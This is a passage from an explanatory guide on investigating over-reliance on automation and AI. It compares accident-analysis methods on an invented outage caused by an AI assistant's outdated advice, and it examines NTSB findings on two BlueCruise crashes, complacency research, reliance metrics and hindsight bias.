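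*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a guide for British road-crash investigators, places fault trees among the methods that break an accident into a sequence of parts. Stanton argues that such methods tend to lead to a search for faulty components and to emphasize human error. In the tree above, "he does not check" is at the bottom of its branch, where an analyst could easily leave it. The analyst can add more events below it, but the two-minute target does not fit either gate well. The target made a skipped check more likely, but an approver could have skipped the check without it or done the check despite it.

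### HFACS

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for aviation accidents. It has 19 categories of cause on four levels and is based on the idea that accidents happen when weaknesses on several levels line up. The analyst starts with a list of causal factors, usually from a completed investigation, and assigns each factor to a level and then to a category.

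| HFACS level | Factors in the invented outage |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The engineer submits the wrong command; the approver passes it without checking |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | A long queue; a screen that does not identify the live server; a confident explanation with no date |
| Unsafe supervision | The team lead keeps the two-minute target after requests double |
| Organisational influences | Nobody maintains the internal pages; the company does not measure the assistant's error rate |

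An HFACS analysis identifies causes at every level where the investigation found factors. Over-reliance would be classified as an unsafe act with preconditions. The assistant's error is harder to classify because the categories describe human factors. An analyst would probably have to record the wrong recommendation as a precondition for the engineer's act. The framework for AI agents by Ezell and colleagues also draws on human-factors methods, but it classifies the agent's errors directly.

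Choosing the category takes judgement, because the log entry would look the same whether the approver decided that a check was unnecessary (a decision error), clicked "approve" out of habit (a skill-based error) or knowingly broke a rule (a violation).

Researchers disagree about how consistently people make such choices. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement between coders. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that only six of the papers had specifically examined agreement between coders, and five of those had found it inadequate.

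Much of the dispute concerns a US military version with about 147 extra codes. Burnham pointed out that coders' high overall agreement when using it came mostly from codes that clearly did not apply. For example, if two coders each choose five of the 147 codes for the same accident and have none in common, they disagree about ten codes but agree that the other 137 do not apply, so their overall agreement is 93 per cent. According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in 2015 because the system was unreliable.

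Shappell replied to Burnham that the extra codes are not part of HFACS. Organisations add them for their own purposes, and he thought the military should have cut their number and kept the framework. He had also worked with Ergai, Cohen and colleagues on a larger test, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016). They had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causal factors after a two-day workshop, and found the results reliable both between people and when the same people repeated the task two weeks later.

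That test gave HFACS favourable conditions, because the researchers had already extracted the factors from accident reports and picked exactly five for each category. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) describes a trial closer to everyday practice. Air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists trained themselves from a workbook, then coded the findings of 14 military incident reports. Agreement on categories was low in both groups. A company that wants to compare its AI incidents using HFACS should therefore train its coders together and test their agreement on its own reports before counting incidents in each category.

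### AcciMap

Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap, published in 1997, is a diagram of an accident across all the levels of a system, from the equipment up to management, regulators and government. It requires evidence about decisions made far from the accident. The analyst lists the people and organisations involved (some analysts draw a separate "Actor Map" for this), places each contributing factor on its level, and draws arrows from each factor to those it influenced. The number of levels can vary. For the outage, five are enough:

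- **Outside the company:** the supplier makes the display of source dates optional.
- **Company management:** managers introduce the assistant to speed up repairs, assign nobody to maintain the internal pages and do not measure the assistant's errors.
- **Team management:** the team lead leaves the two-minute target unchanged.
- **Actions:** the assistant recommends the wrong command, the engineer submits it and the approver passes it.
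- **Equipment and surroundings:** the approval screen does not identify the live server, and the servers have no block.

One chain of arrows runs from the introduction of the assistant to the larger number of requests, then to the lack of time and the skipped check. Another runs from the lack of maintenance to the outdated page and then to the wrong command. The two chains meet at the approval, forming a network of causes with no single root. Over-reliance, if the analyst uses the term at all, describes a point in the middle of the network that has earlier causes.

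AcciMap has been tried on an AI system. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle in Arizona. Stanton applied eight methods to the crash, including all those described here except Five Whys. The journal version of this comparison, *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), recommends using AcciMap with an Actor Map for road crashes.

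### STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which she presents in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. In this model, accidents result from inadequate control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or software, acts on a process and needs feedback about that process's state. Accidents can happen when the controls are too weak or the feedback is missing, late or wrong, even if no component has broken.

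Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. It assumes a physical system, but the software company Red Hat considers it adaptable to service outages and describes five steps. The steps would apply to the invented case as follows.

1. **Assemble basic information.** The loss is three hours without bookings. The safety requirement that failed was that nobody should be able to shut down the live database by mistake.
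2. **Model the safety control structure.** Managers set goals for the team lead, who sets rules and targets for the approver, who controls which commands reach the servers. The assistant supplies information to the engineer. For each of these relationships, the analyst also notes what feedback should come back.
3. **Analyse each component's part in the loss.** The analyst asks what each one was responsible for, what it did and, for the people, why that made sense to them at the time. The approver believed server B was a spare because the request described it that way. As far as he knew, the assistant's earlier commands had worked.
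4. **Identify flaws in the control structure.** Nobody told the approver about the migration or about the assistant's errors. The warning about the outdated page went to a chat channel where nobody had to respond. Managers received figures on speed and none on wrong commands.
5. **Create an improvement programme.** The company might add a block on the live database, show the live server on the approval screen and report wrong commands to both the approvers and the managers.

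An analyst using CAST would probably attribute the outage to controls that let an outdated page determine what happened to a live server, and to a lack of feedback that could have exposed the problem earlier. If the approver over-relied on the assistant, his over-reliance is a symptom, because nobody had given him the information he needed to judge how much to rely on it.

The five methods would treat over-reliance in these ways:

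| Method | Where over-reliance would appear | Cause of the invented outage |
|---|---|---|
| Five Whys | As an endpoint, if the team stops at "he trusted the assistant"; possibly nowhere | One condition, such as pages without an owner or an outdated target |
| Fault tree analysis | As an endpoint at the bottom of a branch ("he does not check") | A combination of the outdated page, two missed errors and the missing block |
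| HFACS | As an unsafe act with preconditions | Factors on each of four levels |
| AcciMap | As an action influenced by decisions higher up | A network of factors inside and outside the company |
| CAST | As a symptom of inadequate control and feedback | Weak controls on live servers and no feedback about wrong commands |

### How far analysts agree

AcciMap and CAST cover more of the system than Five Whys does, but broader coverage is of limited use if every analyst finds different causes. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, in *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012), applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to a gorge-walking accident in which six students and their teacher drowned, and the results differed significantly. In 2019, Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four existing analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causal factors in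 the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65 per cent, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38 per cent. The overlap between an AcciMap analysis and a STAMP analysis was as low as 8 per cent.

An experiment on the Uber crash tested agreement between analysts more directly. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports that 30 safety practitioners received training in AcciMap and CAST, analysed the crash with each method, and repeated both analyses four weeks later. The researchers compared the second round of analyses by ten of the more experienced participants using a hit rate, which is roughly the share of one analyst's entries that another analyst also made. They treated rates above 0.8 as acceptable. The median was 0.42 for AcciMap and 0.57 for CAST.

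Participants did not agree much better with their own earlier analyses than with each other's. Across all 30 people, the average hit rates between analyses done four weeks apart were 0.56 for AcciMap and 0.54 for CAST. In AcciMap, different analysts agreed much less on the arrows linking factors (a hit rate of 0.27) than on the levels where the factors belonged (0.57).

These results probably make both methods look better than they are, because the researchers gave participants the contributing factors, which a real investigator has to find. The results may also favour CAST, because its users had 17 factors to fit into a control structure that the researchers had already drawn, while AcciMap users had 37 factors and could link them as they liked. On the other hand, each analysis lasted only an hour, and most participants were new to the methods.

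Agreement between practitioners and experts is also poorly established. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with the same design, found only a weak to moderate correlation between the two groups' analyses.

As a remedy, Salmon and colleagues, who support AcciMap, recommended adding standard lists of failure types for each field. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) provides one for outdoor activities, with 107 specific factors. The paper on the 2023 experiment also notes that these methods are meant to model how parts of a system interact, and should not be judged quite like an instrument that measures one quantity.

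According to the 2023 paper, when several people analyse an incident, their findings should not all be combined, because pooling unreliable analyses adds false causes along with true ones. If two analysts disagree about whether the two-minute target affected the approval, they should look at how approvers behaved on quiet days, when there was time to check.

### Where to stop asking why

Every cause has causes of its own. The approver skipped the check because of the target, which the team lead had left unchanged because managers valued speed. The managers may have valued speed because clinics had threatened to leave after earlier outages. None of the five methods has a natural stopping point, so investigators have to choose where to stop.

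Organisations often end a causal analysis at a cause that suits them. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) describe in *The problem with root cause analysis* how hospital investigators, short of time and dependent on the organisation they are investigating, may settle on "a cause of mutual convenience". This can leave out causes that the hospital feels unable to fix, including those that lie with equipment suppliers. In the invented case, "the approver should have checked" and "the assistant gave a wrong answer" would both be convenient causes for the company, because neither would require managers to change the approval process.

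Peerally and colleagues give a real example of an investigation that stopped too early. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens in a cataract patient, and the hospital's investigators attributed the error to the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failure to double-check. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens himself. The first investigators had established that the double check failed, but apparently not why.

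The choice of method also influences where an analysis stops. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals and concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. For example, an investigator whose form has a box for "human error" will probably record human error as a cause. The organisation then usually fixes the causes that investigators found.

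The same objection applies to the newer methods. An article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers includes STAMP among the models whose assumptions shape an investigation without investigators noticing. An analyst who uses CAST will look for missing feedback and will nearly always find some, because hardly any organisation has perfect feedback. The analyst still has to show that the missing feedback contributed to the incident. In this case, the question is whether the approver would have opened the inventory if he had known that one in 50 of the assistant's commands was wrong. If approvers in another team received such figures and still skipped the check, the missing feedback is a weak explanation.

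A reasonable rule is to keep tracing causes as long as there is evidence for the next one and someone, inside or outside the organisation, could change it. The report should explain why each line of inquiry stopped. "We did not investigate the supplier's default settings because the supplier refused an interview" is a legitimate reason, and it shows the reader what remains unknown.

Peerally and colleagues criticize root-cause analysis but call it promising. They attribute many of its failures in hospitals to local teams without training in human factors, and recommend using professional investigators and analyzing many incidents together.

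### A rule for choosing

The investigator should use the simplest method that has a place for every factor the evidence suggests. In practice, that means:

- **Five Whys** for a small problem within one team, where the people present can verify each answer. It helps to run a separate chain for every safeguard that failed.
- **Fault tree analysis** for a clearly defined technical event, when logs and documentation show how each part can fail. It is good at exposing missing safeguards and at showing which combinations of failures are sufficient.
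- **HFACS** for comparing many incidents that someone has already investigated, provided the coders have trained together.
- **AcciMap** when several organisations contributed and the investigator has evidence about decisions at the higher levels.
- **CAST** when a check existed and did not work, and the investigator can interview both the people who carried it out and those who designed it.

If a person approved a wrong AI output, CAST is usually the best choice because it requires the analyst to find out what that person knew and what feedback they received. The analyst can first build a fault tree to establish which safeguards failed. The investigator of the invented outage could build the tree from the logs in a day or two and then use CAST to explain the approval.

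The available evidence may rule out analyzing the full control structure. An outside researcher who has the assistant's logs but no interviews can construct most of the fault tree, but would have to guess why the approver did not check. It is better to mark that branch "unknown" than to fill in a control structure with assumptions.

No organisation can run a CAST analysis on every error. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises operators to decide clearly which events to investigate, and to include near misses. If the approver had rejected the command, the clinics would have noticed nothing, but the outdated page, the two-minute target and the unprotected database would still have been there.

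## Testing whether a person over-relied

Investigators have to establish that a person over-relied on a system before they can explain why. A missed error alone does not prove over-reliance, because people also miss errors when they check carefully.

### Six questions

A finding of over-reliance should answer these questions:

1. **Was the system wrong, or beyond its limits?** If it was neither, relying on it did not cause the harm.
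2. **Did the person act on the output or stop monitoring?** A clerk who checked a figure against a faulty ledger made a mistake, but did not over-rely on the AI system that produced the figure.
3. **Was contrary information available in time?** It must have been somewhere the person could look, early enough to act on.
4. **Would a suitable comparator have caught the problem?** The comparator is the person, procedure or baseline against which the investigator judges the checking.
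5. **Did the person know the system's limits?** People can over-rely through ignorance, but then the cause may lie with whoever should have told them.
6. **Can the investigator exclude other explanations?** Tiredness, alcohol or an unreadable screen can produce the same missed error.

Answers to questions 1 to 4 can show that a check failed when it could have worked. The investigator also needs answers to the other two questions to conclude that reliance on the system caused the failure.

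### The San Antonio crash

The NTSB's investigation of the San Antonio crash provides evidence on all six. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on a motorway hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or swerved.

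Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic braking systems that combine radar and cameras to respond to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed at night. The NTSB concluded that the situation was probably beyond the capabilities of the car's collision warning and emergency braking systems. Because the module that stores automation data had recorded nothing of the crash, the evidence cannot rule out that a malfunction also occurred.

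**Monitoring.** The car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant that he had looked away for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. He looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, he alternated between the central screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). His glances at the road add up to 1 second, although another passage in the NTSB's report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds.

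The car's monitoring software still classified him as attentive during those last five seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart its timer, a weakness the NTSB asked Ford to correct.

**Contrary information.** The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on.

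By a rough calculation, he could have used eight seconds of that time to recognise that the Honda was not moving. This assumes a two-second reaction, the slower of two average response times in a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites. It also assumes braking at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typically achievable in such a car on a dry, level road. At 74.7 mph, the car covers about 220 feet during the reaction and 210 feet while braking, so it needs 430 feet to stop. That leaves 870 feet, or eight seconds. He still had about four of those seconds left when the second alert sounded.

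The comparator is a woman who was driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford. She reached the Honda first and avoided it with a quick lane change. She estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph, and her car had no cruise control. She saw the crash in her mirror afterward, and her estimates of the delay varied from 5 to 15 seconds. Her escape is good evidence that an attentive driver could avoid the Honda, although she said she only narrowly missed it and did not recall seeing any lights on it.

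But she was driving manually, so her example cannot show how other BlueCruise users would have done. If most of them would also have hit the Honda, the driver would still have over-relied, but the finding would be more informative about the system than about him.

The NTSB inferred that the driver understood BlueCruise's functions and limitations, since he had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. He very probably knew that he had to watch the road. It is much less certain that he knew the cruise control would not slow for a stationary car when he was driving above 65 mph, because the owner's manual did not mention it.

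Long experience may even have made him less cautious. The NTSB notes that drivers learn from use which situations a system handles well, such as a straight road with little traffic, and may stop paying attention in them. Owning a partly automated car is also weak evidence of understanding it. In a survey of owners cited by the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across three manufacturers.

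**Other explanations.** The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, and a police officer who assessed the driver at the scene saw no signs of intoxication. Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash. A picture the car's camera took two seconds before impact shows the driver's left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. He may have been blinking, and a sleeping driver would not have kept glancing between the screen and the road.

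The driver's second phone is a larger gap, because the NTSB sent several subpoenas to Google, which owned the internet phone number linked to it, but never received the records. The camera picture shows no phone, and the driver's glances went to the central screen, where the car would have displayed his route to a charging station. His lawyer declined the NTSB's requests for an interview, so the only account investigators had from the driver was what he had told the police and Ford.

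### Whether the automation caused the distraction

People also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. To attribute the crash to over-reliance, an investigator has to show that the driver looked away, or at least looked away for longer, because the car was steering itself.

The NTSB defines over-reliance as using automation "without properly monitoring it", using it under conditions outside its design, or both. By this definition, anyone who is distracted while BlueCruise is on has over-relied on it, even a driver who turned round because a child was choking. The definition therefore describes the driver's behaviour without explaining its cause.

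The NTSB's final statement of probable cause is stronger. It attributes the crash to the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system", and disengagement from driving. It uses "likely" only for the navigation system as the source of the distraction. The report's numbered findings instead list distraction and over-reliance as separate reasons, without presenting either as the cause of the other.

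The NTSB based its inference on three facts: the driver's very short glances at the road, the earlier alerts, and the driver's apparent understanding of the system. The alerts are the best evidence. At 75 mph a car travels about 550 feet in five seconds, and someone steering manually would find it hard to stay in lane without looking at the road for that long. BlueCruise made it practical to look away for that long. The glances in the last five seconds are weaker evidence because each look at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices, so someone steering manually might have made the same ones.

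Research on other drivers also supports the inference. The NTSB cites several studies in which people using partial automation handled devices more, or looked away from the road for longer, than they did when driving manually. To apply such results to one crash, let R be the number of times more frequent that long glances away from the road are with automation than without it. If automation adds such glances and prevents none, the share that would not have occurred without it is:

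(R − 1) / R

If long glances are three times as frequent with automation as without it, automation accounts for two-thirds of the long glances drivers make while using it. At one and a half times, it accounts for only one-third, and any particular glance would probably have happened anyway. The NTSB gives no such ratio for BlueCruise. A fair estimate would also have to compare similar roads, because drivers may switch on automation where driving is easy and may look away more there anyway.

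Comparing the driver's own behavior with and without automation would give better evidence. If he kept his eyes on the road when steering manually on the same trip, and began taking five-second glances after switching on BlueCruise, the case for over-reliance would be strong. The car switched between manual driving and automation several times that evening, but Ford's monitoring module stores gaze data only while BlueCruise is on, so it could not provide the comparison.

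The NTSB had good evidence that the driver stopped monitoring the system properly. Its claim that the automation caused his distraction is plausible, mainly because of the two alerts, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Philadelphia: several sufficient explanations

Over-reliance is much harder to isolate in the Philadelphia crash eight days later. At 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E in the same hands-free mode hit a stationary car in a motorway work zone, killing two people. The NTSB gave the probable cause as impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction, probably from a phone, "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. It listed the driver's speed among the contributing factors.

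The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 threshold for presuming impairment. Drunk drivers also hit stationary cars when they aren't using automation. About 30 per cent of US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment.

Her speed left little room for error. The same rough calculation as before gives these results:

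| | San Antonio at 74.7 mph | Philadelphia at 71 mph | Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 1,300 feet | 524 feet | 524 feet |
| Distance needed to react and stop | 430 feet | 400 feet | 210 feet |
| Time left to recognise the danger | 8 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

Even the 1.2 seconds may be an overestimate, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary cars and may have hidden them until then. The Genesis's records were too short to show when it changed lanes. Its driver is also a poor comparison, because she avoided the stationary cars but lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB wrote that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin avoiding the crash, but that does not show that a sober, attentive driver at 71 mph would have managed it.

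The main evidence of over-reliance is an alert 26 seconds before the crash and the probable position of the driver's phone. It was probably at the top of the steering wheel, where the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. The NTSB inferred that she probably held it there to avoid alerts. If so, she knew how the monitoring worked. But the NTSB did not interview her and could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise. She may have held the phone there because it was comfortable to read in that position.

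The report is inconsistent about her familiarity with the system. Its analysis of her actions leaves the question open, but a later passage rules out lack of familiarity as a factor in either crash. She told the police the car was in "auto drive" mode, which may mean she expected it to drive itself, or may just have been her name for the feature.

When a crash has several possible causes, an investigator can ask whether it would still have happened without each one. If the driver had been sober, she might have put the phone away. At 45 mph, the car's emergency braking would have been more likely to help. If she had been steering manually, she might have watched the road, or she might have drifted out of her lane before reaching the stationary cars, and nobody can say which. The NTSB was suitably cautious in its analysis, attributing her disengagement "at least partially" to over-reliance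 and complacency, but it omitted that qualification from the probable cause.

### The dispute over complacency

In both crashes, the NTSB's analysis mentions complacency as well as over-reliance. Researchers have long disagreed about whether complacency explains anything.

Much of the disagreement goes back to an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers performed two flight tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They noticed about 33 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 per cent when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the missed faults. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made the volunteers complacent when they were busy.

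Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed faults do not prove complacency. An operator watching several displays cannot look at all of them at once, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that seldom needs attention. Even an ideal schedule of checks will therefore miss some faults. They argued that researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would check each display, and that only an operator who checks less often than that is complacent.

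A simple model, not theirs, illustrates such a benchmark. Suppose an operator checks a display every T seconds, faults occur at a rate of λ per second, and each check costs as much as leaving a fault undetected for c seconds, because it interrupts other work. On average, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds. The total cost per second is then:

c/T + λT/2

The total time lost to checking and to unnoticed faults is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2c/λ), where c is the time each check takes and λ is the fault rate. With one fault every 10,000 seconds and checks that take half a second, the best interval is 100 seconds. An operator who follows this schedule will notice a fault 50 seconds after it begins, on average, without being complacent. If faults become four times rarer, the best interval doubles to 200 seconds. Checking a more reliable system less often is therefore reasonable,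 as long as the interval does not exceed this benchmark.

The San Antonio case hardly needs an exact benchmark, because no sensible schedule would have a driver at 75 mph watch the road for only one second in five. Euro NCAP, which tests the safety of new cars in Europe, also publishes a threshold. Its top ratings require monitoring systems to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The San Antonio driver exceeded that total, though the records do not show whether he ever looked at the road for two seconds, which would have reset the count. An exact benchmark matters more for the approver in the invented outage, who might have been right to spend only 40 seconds on a request if the assistant was wrong once in 100,000 commands.

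Dekker and Hollnagel raised a more fundamental objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday idea that sounds like a scientific explanation. Writers define it by substituting other labels, such as overconfidence, instead of breaking it down into measurable processes. This makes claims of complacency almost impossible to disprove, and people apply the idea to ever more situations. Accident investigators can easily reason in a circle, concluding that a driver failed to monitor because he was complacent and citing that failure as the evidence of his complacency.

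Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that these concepts are distinct from performance, can be measured, and produce predictions that experiments can contradict. The 1993 experiment partly supports this. Complacency appeared when the workload was heavy and the automation's reliability was constant, and it largely disappeared when people had only one task, which a mere label would not predict.

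Later work also came closer to what Moray and Inagaki had asked for. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had volunteers supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many of those the volunteers looked at. Volunteers who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of them. This measure avoids the circularity because it does not depend on whether anyone made a mistake.

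The defenders are more convincing about laboratory studies, where researchers can vary the workload and record every glance. Dekker and Hollnagel's warning still applies to investigations, because evidence that complacency exists does not show that a particular person was complacent. An investigator can avoid this problem by reporting what the person looked at, for how long, and how that compares with a benchmark, and the word "complacency" adds little once the report includes those facts.

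### Measures of reliance from the laboratory

Experiments on AI advice offer more precise measures. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) propose two, both of which require the person to make a judgement alone, then see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** measures how often people accept help when they need it:

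RAIR = cases where the person was wrong at first, the AI was right, and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** measures how often they resist bad advice:

RSR = cases where the person was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

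Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans. In 20 of them, her first judgement is wrong and the tool is right. She switches to the right answer in 15, so her RAIR is 0.75. In another 10, she is right and the tool is wrong. She keeps her own answer in four, so her RSR is 0.4. She switches to the tool's wrong answer in the other six, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. A single accuracy score would hide this, because she gains 15 correct answers from the tool and loses only six.

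Both measures require a record of the person's first judgement. In most workplaces, the doctor sees the scan and the tool's suggestion together, and the record contains only her final decision. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, she may have abandoned a right answer, which would lower her RSR, or she may have been about to make the same mistake herself, in which case the scan belongs in neither formula. The log entry is identical in both cases. The formulas do not apply to a driver, because monitoring a road does not consist of a first judgement followed by advice.

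An investigator can use other people's judgements to estimate what the person would have decided without the tool. Suppose 20 similar doctors read the same scan without the tool and 8 of them make the same mistake, while 17 of another 20 make it when they see the tool's suggestion. The suggestion then raises the error rate from 40 to 85 per cent, although these figures are rough because the groups are small. This shows that the tool misleads doctors on such a scan, but it cannot prove that the tool misled the doctor under investigation.

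An employer could collect first judgements in advance by asking for them on a random sample of cases. But people who commit to a judgement first may think harder about the advice, so over-reliance could look rarer in the sample than it is in everyday work.

A person can also accept an AI's errors without over-relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates following the AI too often from being unable to tell good advice from bad, by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose a doctor uses a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, and nothing on the screen distinguishes its errors. If she is less accurate on her own, her best policy is to accept every suggestion, including the errors. Relying on the tool less would make her results worse. She needs information that would let her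 recognise the errors.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

An investigator answers all six questions knowing that the harm occurred, and this knowledge distorts judgement. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly.

Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about little-known historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told that an outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when it had not. They were largely unaware of this effect and overestimated what they and others would have known without being told.

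Hindsight bias can change a finding of negligence. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave two groups equivalent evidence. They asked the first whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. They told the second that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent in not taking those precautions. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but a majority of the second found the city negligent. A procedure intended to reduce the bias made no significant difference, so a reminder to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

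Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) showed that knowing the outcome affects judgements of competence. Students read about medical decisions and gambles and were given all the information the decision-maker had. They rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

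Professionals judging their own field do the same. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases of harm to patients. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. An expert panel that knows a patient died may therefore judge a doctor who accepted an AI tool's suggestion more harshly than she deserves.

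Investigators can look for signs of hindsight in their own drafts by comparing the factual section with the analysis. In the NTSB's factual account of San Antonio, the driver told Ford that he might have glanced at the central screen, but in the analysis he reported glancing at it frequently. The factual account also says that his hands were not visible in the camera picture, while the analysis says that he was not touching the steering wheel. These changes may have innocent reasons, and the recorded glances support the main finding without them. But both changes make the driver look more careless, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each.

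The Chevrolet driver is a useful comparator partly because she met the same Honda without knowing that anyone would hit it, so hindsight could not influence what she did. Investigators of office systems can create a similar test. For the invented outage, they could place a comparable harmful command among 50 ordinary requests and give the set to 20 approvers at another company, with the same screen and the same two minutes per request. If 12 of them approve the harmful command, the original approver did what most people in his position would do, and the investigators should look for the cause in the target and the screen.

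A test of whether approvers catch harmful commands will probably underestimate how often they miss them at work. Approvers who know someone is watching tend to check more carefully, and people miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Investigators should therefore include few harmful commands and wait until the test is over to tell participants its purpose.

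## Separating model error from failed oversight

When an investigation finds that a system was wrong and a person failed to stop the error, there is often no single answer to how much of the harm was the person's fault, because neither failure would have done harm without the other. An insurer may still want a percentage to divide the costs, and a manager may want one to choose between a better model and more reviewers.

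Under the usual "but-for" test, a condition is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. If an AI tool recommends the wrong drug, a pharmacist approves it, and the patient is harmed, both the tool's error and the pharmacist's failure to catch it pass the test, because the patient would have been safe without either one. A fault tree would join them with an AND gate.

### An example with 1,000 recommendations

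Suppose an AI tool advises a hospital on whether to give or withhold a drug, and pharmacists confirm or reverse each recommendation. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. The pharmacists always confirm correct recommendations, and every wrong decision harms one patient.

- The pharmacists are hurried and miss 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations, so 25 patients come to harm.
- Diligent pharmacists with enough time would miss 10 per cent, harming 5 patients.
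- Pharmacists with no AI advice would decide wrongly in 24 per cent of the same 50 cases, harming 12 patients.

The investigator can now work out what each change would have prevented in these 50 cases:

| Change | Harms remaining | Harms prevented | Share of the 25 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gives correct advice | 0 | 25 | 100% |
| The pharmacists review diligently | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| The pharmacists decide without the tool | 12 | 13 | 52% |

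The shares for correct advice and diligent review add up to 180 per cent because either change would have prevented the same 20 harms, which are therefore counted twice. Only correct advice would have prevented the other five. The model's share therefore cannot be calculated by subtracting the 80 per cent for diligent review from 100 per cent.

A manager choosing a remedy can use the table as it stands, because the choice depends on how many harms each remedy would prevent and how much it would cost, not on whether the shares add up to 100 per cent. Buying both remedies would prevent 25 harms, not 45.

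The last row can mislead because it leaves out the 950 cases in which the tool was right. If unaided pharmacists would have made mistakes in 4 per cent of those, they would have harmed another 38 patients, for a total of 50. The tool would then have halved the total number of harms, even though its wrong advice led to some of those that occurred.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses this kind of overall comparison to judge the decision to deploy an AI system. It measures blameworthiness by how much the system raises the probability of a wrong decision compared with people working alone, and reduces that blameworthiness if the system saves money or time. On these figures, the hospital's blameworthiness for introducing the tool is zero, but the hospital could still have prevented 20 of the 25 harms by giving its pharmacists more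 time.

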